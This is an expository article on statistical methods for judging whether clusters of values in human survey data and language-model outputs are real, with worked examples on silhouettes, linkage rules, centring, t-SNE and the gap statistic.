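# Testing whether clusters of values in human and model data are real

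## What it means to say that values form clusters

Cluster analysis uses statistical methods to sort objects into groups of similar members. Social scientists use it to group countries and people by their values, meaning what they hold to be important or right. More recently, researchers have done the same with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Researchers usually conclude that the countries, people or models fall into a few distinct groups.

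Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a claim of this kind in *Do LLMs Have Values?* They scored about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international poll on beliefs and attitudes, on the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. They report five "discrete" archetypes, from the Curious Idealist (37.1% of respondents) to the Dynamic Challenger (10.5%). But they also describe the space these people occupy as "densely interconnected", which is hard to reconcile with "discrete". If people fill the space without gaps, then the researchers chose the number five, and four or nine archetypes might have described the data equally well.

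### The table underneath

Any claim that values form clusters starts from a table. Each row is a unit, each column is a score, and the scores in a row make up that unit's value profile.

*CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2025) tested 17 language models on 2,182 everyday dilemmas, each with ten possible answers, one for each of the ten cultural regions in GLOBE, a 2004 study of 62 societies. A model's profile is how often it picked each region's answer. GLOBE itself provides a table of countries, and *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) provides a table of raters, people who score language models' answers.

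| Units | Rows | Columns | One cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries (GLOBE) | 62 societies | nine cultural dimensions | a society's score for assertiveness |
| Raters (Kirk and colleagues) | 1,500 people | how much factuality, creativity and other traits of a model matter | a person's mark for creativity, from 0 to 100 |
| Models (Rahman and Salam) | 17 language models | ten regional kinds of advice | 30.6%, Claude-4 Sonnet's share of Nordic answers |

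A formula then turns any two rows into a single number, the distance between the two units. Most clustering methods work from these distances.

### Three ways of making groups

The best-known method, k-means, requires the user to choose the number of groups, k, in advance. The program places k centres among the units and assigns each unit to its nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average of its units, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The aim is to minimise the sum of squared distances between units and their centres. Because every unit has a nearest centre, k-means puts every unit in a group, even if no empty space separates the groups.

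Hierarchical clustering usually starts with every unit alone. It joins the two closest units, then the next closest pair of units or groups, until one group holds everything. A linkage rule defines what "closest" means for groups with several members. The mergers form a tree, called a dendrogram, and cutting the tree at some height gives a partition, which assigns every unit to a group. *Clustering Algorithms*, a review of methods for genomics, points out that each level of the tree is a different partition. A tree of 62 countries therefore contains a partition into k groups for every k from 1 to 62, and it would do so even if the scores were random numbers.

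Mixture models work differently. They treat the data as draws from several overlapping populations:

f(x) = π₁f₁(x) + π₂f₂(x) + … + πₖfₖ(x)

Each f on the right is a simple distribution, often a bell curve, and the weights π add up to 1. Software adjusts the weights and distributions until the sum fits the data as well as possible, then gives each unit a probability of belonging to each component. Latent class models do this for categorical answers such as yes and no, usually assuming that answers are independent within a class.

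Mixture models at least let a researcher compare a fit with one component to a fit with two. But if a single population is skewed, two bell curves will fit it better than one. Latent class models have a related weakness. They assume that answers are uncorrelated within a class, so they have to account for correlated answers by adding classes, even where people differ only by degree.

*Trusting our machines*, a paper on single-molecule experiments, demonstrates the problem with 2,000 samples that vary along one bell curve. A mixture model, a simple threshold, and the sign of each sample's position along the main direction of variation all split the samples into two groups at the curve's mean.

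### Two humps and one hump

People in two countries might rate the importance of tradition from 0 to 100. In one country, the distribution of ratings has two humps, around 25 and 75, with hardly anybody at 50. In the other, it has one broad hump that peaks at 50 and thins out on both sides. With k set to 2, k-means splits both distributions at about 50 and produces a traditional group and a non-traditional group in each country.

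If the distribution of answers has two humps, a cut at 50 falls where there are few answers, and moving it to 45 or 55 reassigns almost nobody. The humps are clusters, which are sets of units close to each other with few units between them. If the distribution has one hump, the cut falls where answers are most common. Two people who answered 49 and 51 then land in opposite groups, although they are more like each other than like most of their own group. This distribution is a gradient, and any point chosen to divide it into groups is arbitrary.

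For example, Kirk and colleagues asked the raters in the table above how important it is that a model reflects their own values. The answers followed an almost normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. On an exact bell curve with those figures, k-means would divide the answers into one group averaging about 33 and another averaging about 75. This split would account for 64% of the variance, as would splitting any bell curve at its mean. In a results table, the two groups would look like camps with opposed views on alignment.

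The same idea applies when each unit has several scores, though it is harder to draw. The gap between clusters can run diagonally, so the units can form two separate clouds even when each score, plotted alone, shows only one hump. Members of a cluster also don't have to agree on everything. *Biased perceptions of public opinion don't define echo chambers*, a 2025 survey study of what people believe the majority thinks, states that members of a group may differ on some beliefs and share a few with other groups, as long as the group as a whole is separable from the others.

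### Two scores for judging a partition

The silhouette measures how well each unit fits its group. Let a be the unit's average distance to the other members of its own group, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Then

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the unit is far closer to its own group than to any other, 0 means it lies between two groups, and a negative score means it is closer to the other group. Rousseeuw (1987) introduced the score in *Silhouettes* and tried it on twelve countries, using Belgian political science students' ratings of how different each pair seemed. With two groups, one held four Communist countries and India, and the average silhouette was 0.28. India scored −0.04, so it was slightly closer to the other group. With three groups, India moved to a group with Brazil and Zaire, and the average rose to 0.33.

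Rousseeuw wrote that such a score is needed because partitioning methods "always come up with k groups, whatever the data are like". He also warned against taking a high average at face value. For example, seven identical units and one distant outlier average 0.88. A more serious limitation here is that b requires a second group, so the silhouette is undefined for k = 1 and can't be used to compare a split into two or three groups with no split at all.

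If a bell curve is cut at its mean, the two halves have an average silhouette of about 0.55. DataScience+'s *Your clusters are stable. That doesn’t mean they are real* repeats the usual rule of thumb that a value below 0.25 means no substantial structure and 0.25 to 0.50 means weak structure. The two halves score above both ranges, even though a bell curve has only one peak.

The adjusted Rand index compares two partitions of the same units. Go through every pair of units and ask whether both partitions treat the pair alike, either together in both or apart in both. The share of such pairs is the Rand index. Some agreement would arise by luck, so the adjusted version subtracts the agreement expected by chance and rescales:

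adjusted index = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

On the adjusted index, identical partitions score 1, and partitions that agree no more than chance score about 0. Rousseeuw's two partitions of the twelve countries agree on 50 of the 66 pairs, a proportion of 0.76. Random groups of the same sizes would agree on about 0.51, so the adjusted index is only 0.50.

### Four things "real" can mean

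Researchers who call their groups real may mean any of four things: the data differ from data without clusters (existence), the same groups appear in new samples (replication), the groups also appear under other reasonable analyses (robustness), or the groups predict something outside the data used to form them (prediction). It helps to keep these claims separate because one can be true of a grouping when another is false.

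The picture of the two humps raises the question of whether clusters exist. Hennig and Lin (2015) ask this about social class in *Flexible parametric bootstrap for testing homogeneity against clustering*, using data on the savings, income, education and occupation of 17,430 Americans. Class boundaries might correspond to something in the data, or they might be an artificial, though possibly useful, way to divide a population that has no clear boundaries. To find out, researchers need to compare the real data with simulated data that share its other features but contain no clusters.

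How to test whether clusters replicate depends on what is being clustered. Ullmann, Hennig and Boulesteix (2021), in *Validation of cluster analysis results on validation data*, distinguish between clustering a sample to learn about its population and clustering a fixed set of things that matter individually. Raters are normally a sample, so the test is whether new raters form the same groups. Countries are a fixed set, so a researcher can survey different people in each country and check whether the same countries cluster together. In one procedure for samples, described in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023), researchers find clusters in 70% of the data, train a classifier to recognise them, apply it to the remaining 30%, and use the adjusted Rand index to compare its labels with clusters found independently in that 30%.

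Groups can replicate very well even when the data don't have separate humps. An unsigned DataScience+ post illustrates this with 1,310 coffees that tasters had scored on six qualities. The scores rise and fall together, and a test along their main direction of variation showed no sign of more than one hump. Yet when the coffees were divided into three groups, almost the same groups appeared in resampled data, with an average overlap of 0.963 on a scale from 0 to 1. This can happen because the best places to divide a smooth, elongated cloud of points are predictable.

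A cluster is robust if it still appears after reasonable changes to the analyst's choices of scores, distance measure, algorithm and number of clusters (k). Gelman and Hennig (2015), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, argue that no unique "objective" analysis exists, and that researchers should justify their choices openly and try the alternatives when more than one is defensible. It can be hard to decide which changes are reasonable. A method built to find round, compact groups will miss a long, thin one, so its failure to find one is weak evidence that no such group exists. But if a country changes groups whenever an analyst switches between defensible distance measures, its membership mostly reflects the choice of measure.

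Many users of a grouping care most about what it predicts. Ullmann and colleagues give the example of cancer patients grouped by gene activity. If the groups differ in survival, doctors have learned something from the grouping. For values, the outcome might be how people vote or which chatbot answers they prefer. But groups made by cutting a gradient can also predict outcomes. People in the upper half of a tradition scale may well vote differently from those in the lower half, and the uncut scale would usually predict their votes better. Prediction is therefore evidence for groups only if membership predicts something that the original scores don't.

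A clustering algorithm may also group data by something other than values. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) ran k-means on a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The two resulting clusters separated yes/no questions from open-ended ones and narrow topics from broad ones, and they were poorly separated from each other, with low silhouette scores. Yet classifiers trained on labelled examples could detect values in the same activations fairly well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.78. So values can be detectable in data without forming clusters.

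### Useful groups, and what counts as a cluster

Dividing data into groups can be useful even when the data contain no separate clusters. *Denoised MDS-UPDRS part-III scores yield new patterns of progression heterogeneity*, a study of early Parkinson's disease, found that patients' symptom scores form a single hump. It then divided the patients into four "neighborhoods", as a compromise between capturing variety and keeping each group large enough for reliable statistics. That seems fair, because the study doesn't present the four as kinds of patient. Van Mechelen, Hennig and Kiers (2023), in *Onset of an outline map to get a hold on the jungle*, call this constructing groups, as opposed to finding them, though they add that the line between the two is less sharp than it looks.

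In *What are the true clusters?* (2015), the statistician Christian Hennig argues that data have no single true clustering, because what counts as a cluster depends on what the clustering is for. He lists thirteen properties that people want from clusters, including small distances within clusters, large distances between them, stability, and good representation by a central member. Some of these conflict. For example, a dense region can be long, with its ends far apart, and a method that requires small distances within clusters will split it. Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering*, likewise hold that a clustering can't be judged apart from its end use.

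One of Hennig's examples is a distribution built from five bell curves. Two of them overlap so much that the whole has only four humps, and with a suitable cut-off it has three separate dense regions. The number of clusters is therefore five, four or three, depending on whether a cluster is defined as a bell curve, a hump or a dense region. A real category can also produce no clusters in a particular dataset. Men and women are a meaningful division of humanity, but their answers to a given attitude survey may not differ at all.

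Hennig wants researchers to say which concept of a cluster they mean and then test whether the data contradict it. Researchers who claim that values fall into "distinct" or "discrete" groups have already chosen a concept, because those words imply gaps between the groups, which a test can look for.

Hennig and Lin point out that the score a researcher chooses for such a test determines what "clustering" means in it. A negative result with the silhouette is evidence against compact, well-separated groups but doesn't rule out other shapes. Hennig also cites a mathematical limit from a 1988 paper by David Donoho. For any distribution with a given number of humps, there are others with more humps so close to it that no amount of data could tell them apart. Data can therefore show that there are at least two humps, but never that there is only one. A researcher who looks for gaps and finds none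 has not proved a gradient, and anyone who says the groups are distinct still has to show the gaps.

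## How scaling, distance and linkage shape the groups

Whether a table of values shows gaps depends partly on how the analyst prepares it for clustering. *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015), a handbook chapter, repeats an older list of seven steps in a cluster analysis that require decisions. An analyst of values has to pick the items, decide whether to rescale them, whether to subtract each respondent's average and whether to reduce the scores to fewer dimensions, and then choose a distance and a linkage rule. Several options are usually defensible at each step. Most of these choices change little if the groups lie far apart, but otherwise they can change which respondents are grouped together.

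### Items and their scales

The Human Values Scale, part of the European Social Survey since 2002, consists of 21 short descriptions of people. Respondents mark how similar they are to each person on a six-point scale. According to GESIS, a German institute that documents survey scales, three descriptions measure universalism (concern for all people and for nature), and two measure each of Schwartz's other nine values. An analyst can compare people on the 21 answers or on the ten value averages. Universalism accounts for three of the 21 answers (14%) but one of the ten averages (10%). *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), the manual for a newer Schwartz questionnaire, explains how to score it as 19 values, as the earlier ten, or as a few broad types.

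Items with more widely spread answers also count for more in the distance between people, even if nobody chose to weight them more heavily. If two people are drawn at random, their squared difference on an item averages twice the item's variance. Among the survey's 54,673 respondents in 2012, the standard deviation was 1.40 for answers about being rich and 0.99 for answers about helping the people around you. The item on wealth therefore adds about twice as much to the average squared distance as the item on helping.

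Standardising removes this difference. For each column, the analyst computes

z = (score − column mean) / column standard deviation

and every column then has the same spread. This is clearly necessary when one item runs from 1 to 6 and another from 0 to 100. It is less obviously right when all items share a scale, because a column may have a large spread precisely because it contains clusters. Take the ratings of tradition with humps at 25 and 75, and suppose each hump has a standard deviation of 5. The variance is then 650, of which 625 comes from the distance between the humps. Put a one-humped item with a variance of 100 next to it. In the raw scores, tradition supplies 87% of the average squared distance between people. After standardising, it supplies 50%, and the item without clusters blurs the gap more than before.

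### Centring each respondent's scores

Standardising adjusts each column of the table. Researchers who use Schwartz's values usually also adjust each row by centring, which means subtracting each respondent's average rating from all of that respondent's scores. Someone whose ratings average 5 and who gives tradition a 4 ends up with −1 for tradition, as does someone whose ratings average 3 and who gives it a 2.

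The usual reason for centring ratings, which means subtracting each respondent's average rating from their answers, is that people use answer scales differently, and some agree with almost any statement. Schwartz also holds that behaviour depends on trade-offs between values, so researchers should measure each value's importance relative to the others. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, measured how much information centring discards in five samples, ranging from 69 students to 2,261 British residents. The first principal component, the direction along which respondents differ most, accounted for between 27% and 46% of the variance. Respondents' positions along it correlated at 0.978 or higher with their average ratings, so centring removes almost exactly the largest difference between respondents.

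K-means with two groups will probably separate people who rate everything high from people who rate everything low if the scores are uncentred, because dividing the data along the direction of greatest variation usually reduces squared distances the most. This split can't appear if each person's scores are centred.

Researchers disagree about whether such a split would reflect values at all. Borg and Bardi argue that people who rate every value low may be less guided by values, and so the average rating can be meaningful. They also cite a longitudinal study in which He and van de Vijver advise against correcting for response styles, because those styles overlap with personality and values. GESIS recommends centred scores for comparing the priorities of individuals or groups, and raw scores for factor analysis and for regressions with several values as predictors. It does not list clustering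 under either, but clustering compares individuals, so the reasoning behind the recommendation favours centring.

In *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, Rudnev (2021) tested centring, a form of ipsatization, on simulated data. Centring gave more accurate value scores when all the ratings shared a common factor, except when the values themselves were consistently and positively correlated. He concluded that both centring and not centring can cause bias, and that no general advice is possible. The exception could matter a lot in practice, because between 76% and 100% of the correlations between values in Borg and Bardi's samples were positive. Either a habit of agreeing or values that really rise and fall together would produce this pattern, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell which.

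Centring also creates some opposition between values, because each person's centred scores must sum to zero and a high score on one value forces lower scores elsewhere. Ten unrelated scores with equal spread would correlate with each other at −0.11 after centring. Borg and Bardi give an example from a meta-analysis of 60 studies, in which the value of power correlated with the personality trait of agreeableness at −0.25 in raw scores and −0.57 in centred ones. An analyst who finds a group high on power and low on everything else should check whether it also appears in the raw scores.

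### Fewer dimensions, and gaps that appear in plots

Ten or 21 columns are hard to picture, so analysts often reduce them to two. Principal component analysis does this by projecting the data onto the two directions of greatest variance. Because the projection is linear, an empty band in the plot corresponds to an empty band in the data. But the projection can hide a gap in the data if the gap lies along a direction in which people differ little overall.

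Two newer methods, t-SNE and UMAP, don't have that guarantee. They try to keep each unit's neighbours nearby and give up on reproducing distances. For every unit i, t-SNE computes how large a share each other unit j has among i's neighbours:

p(j|i) = exp(−d²ᵢⱼ / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d²ᵢₖ / 2σᵢ²)

Here d is a distance and k runs over all units other than i. The program chooses σᵢ separately for each unit so that every unit has about the same effective number of neighbours, whether its region is crowded or sparse. It then arranges points on the page so that shares computed from the points' positions, using a different formula, match the original shares as closely as possible.

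Adding the same constant C to every squared distance doesn't change the plots that t-SNE can produce. The top of the fraction and every term at the bottom shrink by the same factor, exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels, so the shares stay the same. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) build the main result of *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* on this property. For example, suppose the squared distance is 1 between units in the same group and 9 between units in different groups, which gives a silhouette of 0.67. Adding 100 to both makes the unsquared distances 10.05 and 10.44. The silhouette falls to 0.04, but t-SNE can still draw the same picture of two separate clusters.

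Bergam and colleagues also did this with real data on 2,638 cells, constructing an "impostor" dataset with much weaker clusters but an almost indistinguishable plot. In another demonstration, they started from 200 points all equally far from each other and produced strikingly different plots by changing the squared distances by no more than 1%. t-SNE also can't show an outlier as far away from all the other points, and often places it in a cluster. A country with unique values could therefore look like an ordinary member of a group.

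These constructions can need almost as many dimensions as there are units, and a table of people's scores on ten values has far fewer, so the result is more worrying for data with thousands of columns, such as a language model's internal activations. But t-SNE stretches distances by the same mechanism in small tables, so white space in a t-SNE plot is poor evidence of a gap there too.

UMAP links each unit to its nearest neighbours (15 by default in a common implementation), then pulls linked units together and pushes others apart. This layout step involves chance, and *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) shows UMAP plots of the same data, with the same settings, that differ in layout and contain visual artefacts. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) presents datasets whose clear clusters do not appear in plots made with t-SNE, a similar method. A better score on t-SNE's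 own objective can go with a worse picture of the clusters. It is safer to cluster the original scores and use the plot only as an illustration.

### What counts as close

The analyst now needs a distance. *Benchmarking in cluster analysis*, a 2018 white paper, speaks of "an unlimited wealth of proximity measures", but studies of values can get a long way with a few. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two profiles x and y:

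d(x, y) = √ Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Correlation distance is 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the two profiles:

r = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² )

It runs from 0, when the profiles rise and fall together, to 2, when they are exact opposites. If the profiles are shares that add up to 1, such as the share of answers a language model picks from each cultural region, analysts can use the symmetrised Kullback-Leibler distance:

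J(p, q) = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Suppose three people rate three values as A = (1, 2, 3), B = (4, 5, 6) and C = (3, 2, 1). A and B rank the values identically, but B rates each one three points higher. A and C have the same average but opposite rankings. The last row of the table uses shares, which are each profile's ratings divided by their sum.

| Distance | A to B | A to C | B to C | Closest pair |
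|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 5.20 | 2.83 | 5.92 | A and C |
| Euclidean, after centring | 0 | 2.83 | 2.83 | A and B |
| Correlation | 0 | 2 | 2 | A and B |
| Symmetrised Kullback-Leibler | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.35 | A and B |

Euclidean distance pairs two people who disagree about everything except the middle value. The reason is that the squared distance is a sum of two parts, one for the difference in averages and one for the difference in shape:

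d² = m(x̄ − ȳ)² + (squared distance between the centred profiles)

where m is the number of scores. Between A and B the first part is 3 × 3² = 27 and the second is 0. Between A and C the first is 0 and the second is 8. So the choice of distance partly repeats the choice about centring, and an analyst who has a view on whether average ratings mean anything already has a reason to prefer one row of the table.

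Correlation distance ignores how strongly people feel. A nearly indifferent person who answers 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 is at distance 0 from someone who answers 1, 3.5 and 6. If the first person had answered 4.2, 4.1 and 4.0 instead, the distance would be 2, the maximum. Tiny changes in answers can therefore move people with nearly flat profiles between groups, and the correlation is undefined for a completely flat profile.

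The Kullback-Leibler distance is sensitive to rare answers. If one model picks an answer 1% of the time and another never does, the formula divides by zero and the distance is infinite. Analysts usually replace the zero with a small number, but the distance then depends on the number they choose. With 0.001 in place of zero, this answer adds 0.021 to the distance, and with 0.000001 it adds 0.092. A difference between 30% and 35% on a common answer adds only 0.008.

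### Which groups merge

Each of the common linkage rules tends to produce groups of a certain kind. The table shows the two groups that four of these rules produce when the tree is cut at two groups, using six units with one score each (0, 1.0, 2.1, 3.0, 4.2 and 5.7).

| Linkage | Distance between two groups | Known bias | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | smallest distance between their members | chaining: long strings of units | 5 + 1 |
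| Complete | largest distance between their members | compact groups of similar width | 4 + 2 |
| Average | mean of all distances between their members | splits off outliers | 4 + 2 |
| Ward | increase in squared distances to the group mean if they merge | groups of similar size | 4 + 2 |

Single linkage uses only the gaps between neighbours. The gaps here are 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, so it joins the first five units and leaves out the one at 5.7. This makes it good at finding long, thin clusters, but a few people with in-between values are enough to merge two real clusters.

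The other three rules first join 2.1 with 3.0, then 0 with 1.0, and then 4.2 with 5.7. The middle pair next joins whichever neighbouring pair is closer. Under complete linkage, it is 3.0 from the lower pair and 3.6 from the upper pair. Under average linkage, these distances are 2.05 and 2.4. Under Ward's rule, joining the lower pair increases the within-group sum of squares by 4.20, compared with 5.76 for the upper pair. All three rules therefore join the middle pair to the lower pair, which gives one group of four values and one of two.

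The best k-means split is 3 + 3, with a total squared distance of 5.87 between the units and their group means, compared with 6.23 for the 4 + 2 split. Ward's rule is also designed to keep this total low, but it makes one merger at a time and can't undo the early union of 2.1 and 3.0. K-means can miss the best split too. If it starts from the 4 + 2 split, the two centres are at 1.525 and 4.95, the unit at 3.0 is nearer to the lower one, and no unit changes group. Analysts therefore run k-means from many starting points and keep the split with the lowest total.

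So the same six numbers yield three different partitions. The same effect occurs in real data. *Computational cluster validation for microarray data analysis* (Giancarlo, Scaturro and Utro, 2008) compared linkage rules on gene data, always with Euclidean distance. One of its methods for choosing the number of groups was a fast version of the gap statistic, which compares the tightness of the groups with that in featureless data. For 698 yeast genes, this method suggested three groups with average linkage, seven with complete linkage, and one, meaning no clusters, with single linkage. For 38 leukaemia patients with three known types of disease, it suggested three groups with all three linkages. We would hope for such agreement when clusters are well separated, but the linkages disagreed on 80 lymphoma samples, which also had three known classes. Average and complete linkage led to two groups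 there, and single linkage led to one.

### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

*An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (Kleinberg, 2002) proves that no clustering method can have all of three reasonable properties, so we shouldn't expect a better method to make these choices unnecessary. The theorem covers methods that take the distances between units and return a partition. The first property, scale invariance, means that multiplying all distances by the same positive number doesn't change the groups. The second, richness, means that every possible partition is the answer for some set of distances. The third, consistency, means that the groups stay the same if distances within groups shrink and distances between groups grow.

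A method can satisfy any two of the three properties, and with single linkage the stopping rule determines which one fails. If the analyst always stops at two groups, no set of distances can produce three, so richness fails. If the analyst instead joins units less than 1.3 apart, the six units above form groups of five and one. Doubling the scores makes every gap at least 1.8, so each unit stands alone and scale invariance fails.

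A limit that adapts to the data fixes this but breaks consistency. If the limit is a fifth of the largest distance, it is 1.14 for the six units and gives three groups: the lowest four units, the one at 4.2 and the one at 5.7. Moving the last unit from 5.7 to 20 increases only distances between groups, but it also raises the limit to 4, so the unit at 4.2 joins the lowest four.

Most people would probably say that the new answer is right, because the unit at 4.2 looks like part of the lower group once the last unit is so far away. This is the main objection to the theorem's assumptions. Ackerman and Ben-David give a similar example in *Measures of Clustering Quality*, in which six good groups move until three larger groups fit better. They argue that the six groups are no worse than before, but a better partition now exists and consistency forbids a method from switching to it. When they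 restate the properties as requirements for a score of a partition's quality, the properties no longer contradict each other.

*Clustering Redemption* (Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn, 2018) still applies Kleinberg's three properties to clustering methods, but requires consistency only while the best number of groups stays the same. Single linkage then satisfies all three properties. So does k-means, if each unit is more than 5.3 times as far from any other group's centre as from its own and no group is more than one and a half times as large as another. *Wide Gaps and Clustering Axioms* (2023) shows that a version of k-means satisfies Kleinberg's original properties if the gaps between groups are very wide. Both k-means results require well-separated groups, which data that vary along a gradient do not have.

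The theorem concerns how a method behaves across all possible datasets, so it doesn't imply that clusters don't exist, that all methods are equally good, or that a particular grouping of countries is wrong. It does mean that an analyst can't defend a partition by saying the algorithm was neutral, since every algorithm involves a trade-off.

### Running the defensible analyses side by side

Since several analyses are defensible, a result can be checked by running them all, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) explains that the uncertainty of a result includes the variation between defensible analyses as well as sampling error, and that a single reported analysis leaves that variation out.

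The number of combinations grows quickly. *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* (2023) puts the median number used in practice in the thousands. A small multiverse analysis of Schwartz's values might use 21 items or ten averages, standardised or not and centred or not, which makes eight tables. Running four linkages and k-means on each table with Euclidean distance gives 40 analyses. Correlation distance adds only 12, because Ward's rule and k-means assume Euclidean distances and centring has no effect on a correlation. Including the centred tables for correlation distance would count the same partitions twice and make the groups look more robust than they are.

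For each number of groups, the analyst then computes the adjusted Rand index for every pair of partitions (1,326 pairs here) and reports the whole spread. It also helps to change one choice at a time. If the index stays near 1 when the linkage changes but drops to 0.2 when centring does, the groups depend on how the analyst interprets an average rating. The analyst should fix the list of analyses beforehand, because it is easy to decide afterwards that an inconvenient one was unreasonable.

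With the six units, the four linkages and k-means give ten pairs of partitions. Complete, average and Ward linkage produce the same partition, so the three pairs among them score 1. An article that reported only these three linkages would give the impression that the methods agree perfectly. Each of these linkages scores 0.35 against single linkage and 0.32 against k-means, and single linkage and k-means score exactly 0 against each other.

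Finally, the analyst reports which units never change group. Group names are arbitrary, so the analyst counts how often each pair of units shares a group. The units at 0, 1.0 and 2.1 share a group in all five analyses, and the unit at 5.7 is never with them. The units at 3.0 and 4.2 each join those three in some analyses and the unit at 5.7 in others.

Agreement among all the analyses doesn't prove that the clusters are real, because they may all have cut a gradient in the same place. A core of units that never change group isn't proof either, because units at opposite ends of a gradient will seldom land in the same group, whatever the method.

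## The gap statistic and the choice of the number of groups

After choosing the scores, the distance and the algorithm, an analyst still has to choose k, the number of groups. Choosing the k with the tightest groups doesn't work, because the largest k always has the tightest groups. Splitting a group and giving each part its own mean reduces the sum of squared distances to the group means, unless both parts had the same mean. For the six units with scores of 0, 1.0, 2.1, 3.0, 4.2 and 5.7, the smallest possible sum is 21.9 with one group, 5.9 with two, 2.0 with three, 0.9 with four, 0.4 with five and 0 with six.

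Many analysts therefore plot the sum against k and look for an "elbow" after which the sum falls only slowly. But scores spread evenly along a line also produce a bend, because their sum drops to a quarter of its original size with two groups, a ninth with three and a sixteenth with four. The silhouette is undefined for one group, so its highest value always occurs at a k of two or more, whether or not the groups are real.

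In *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001) proposed the gap statistic. It compares how much the spread within groups falls as more groups are added with how much it would fall in featureless data. The method can return one group, so it can be used to check whether the data has separate clusters at all.

### Computing the statistic

1. Cluster the data for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and compute the spread within groups each time:

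   W_k = Σ D_r / (2n_r)

Here n_r is the number of units in group r, and D_r is the sum of the squared distances between the group's members, counting each pair twice. With Euclidean distance, W_k equals the sum of squared distances from each unit to its group's mean.

2. Generate B reference datasets of the same size without clusters. The simpler method draws each column evenly (uniformly) over its observed range. The other method draws points evenly from a box aligned with the data's principal components, then rotates them back to the original columns.

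3. Cluster each reference dataset in the same way, and subtract the log spread of the real data from the average log spread of the reference data:

   Gap(k) = average of log W*_k − log W_k

4. Compute the standard deviation sd_k of the B reference values of log W*_k, and increase it slightly because B is finite:

   s_k = sd_k · √(1 + 1/B)

5. Choose the smallest k for which

   Gap(k) ≥ Gap(k+1) − s_(k+1)

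Because the statistic uses logarithms, it compares proportional falls in spread. An extra group has to reduce the spread by a clearly larger proportion in the real data than in the reference data.

*Clustering trajectories of modelled estimates* (2026) applies the rule to countries, grouped by their burden of cardiovascular disease. The gap was 0.530 for two groups, 0.608 for three and 0.617 for four, with standard errors of 0.016 for three and 0.015 for four. The rule rejects two groups, because 0.530 is below 0.608 − 0.016 = 0.592, and selects three, because 0.608 is above 0.617 − 0.015 = 0.602. But the silhouette was highest for two groups. The third group consisted largely of countries with very uncertain estimates, and a rule that accounted for this uncertainty also selected two groups.

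### One bell curve and two

In a large sample with a single score, the statistic can be worked out by hand. The reference data are spread evenly over a range. Each half of the range is half as wide, so its variance is a quarter of the original, and log W falls by ln 4 = 1.386. A bell curve cut at its mean keeps 36.3% of its variance within the two halves, and log W falls by only 1.012. The difference is

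Gap(2) − Gap(1) = 1.012 − 1.386 = −0.374

and the rule correctly selects one group. This is the same split that accounts for 64% of the variance and has an average silhouette of 0.55, which looked respectable on its own. With one score, a split into two groups has to account for more than 75% of the variance to pass.

Now suppose the population consists of two bell curves of equal size and width. The table gives the distance between their centres in standard deviations of one curve.

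| Distance between centres | Humps | Fall in log W | Gap(2) − Gap(1) | Groups selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one | 1.012 | −0.374 | one |
| 2.5 | two | 1.246 | −0.140 | one |
| 3.0 | two | 1.376 | −0.010 | one |
| 3.5 | two | 1.523 | +0.137 | two |

Two humps appear as soon as the distance between the groups' centers exceeds 2 standard deviations, but the statistic only switches to two groups at about 3.03, where the density halfway between the humps is 63% of the density at their peaks. The ratings of tradition, with humps at 25 and 75, are easily classified as two groups because the humps are ten standard deviations apart. When the dip is shallower than 63%, the statistic still gives one group, so that result is weak evidence against two overlapping groups.

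Small samples make the test stricter still, because Gap(2) must exceed Gap(1) by more than s₂, which is roughly 0.89 / √n for a single score. With 62 countries, s₂ is about 0.11 and the centres have to be about 3.4 standard deviations apart. With 17 language models, s₂ is about 0.22 and the distance rises to about 3.8. These distances are averages, so a particular set of 17 models could easily pass at a smaller distance or fail at a larger one.

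### Correlated answers

With several columns, the choice of reference data can decide the result. For two scores with equal ranges, the simple reference fills a square evenly, and cutting the square in half removes 37.5% of its variance. If the real data form a single bell-shaped cloud in which the two scores have equal variance and a positive correlation of ρ, cutting the cloud in half across its long direction removes a share of (1 + ρ)/π. This share is more than 37.5% when ρ exceeds 0.18, so the statistic would reject one group even though the data contain no clusters.

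The problem gets worse with more columns. With m columns of equal range, the best cut through the simple reference removes 0.75/m of the variance. In a bell-shaped cloud, the best cut removes 0.637 times the share of variance along the first principal component. The gap statistic therefore wrongly rejects a single group whenever that share exceeds 1.18/m, or about 12% for ten values. In the five samples that Borg and Bardi studied, the share was between 27% and 46%. An analyst who uses this reference to cluster uncentred ratings of ten values will probably find groups even if there are none.

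Aligning the box with the principal components largely solves this. If the box's sides are proportional to the data's spread along each component, the best split into two groups removes 0.75 of the first component's share of the variance, compared with 0.637 for the bell-shaped cloud, so the statistic selects one group however strong the correlation is.

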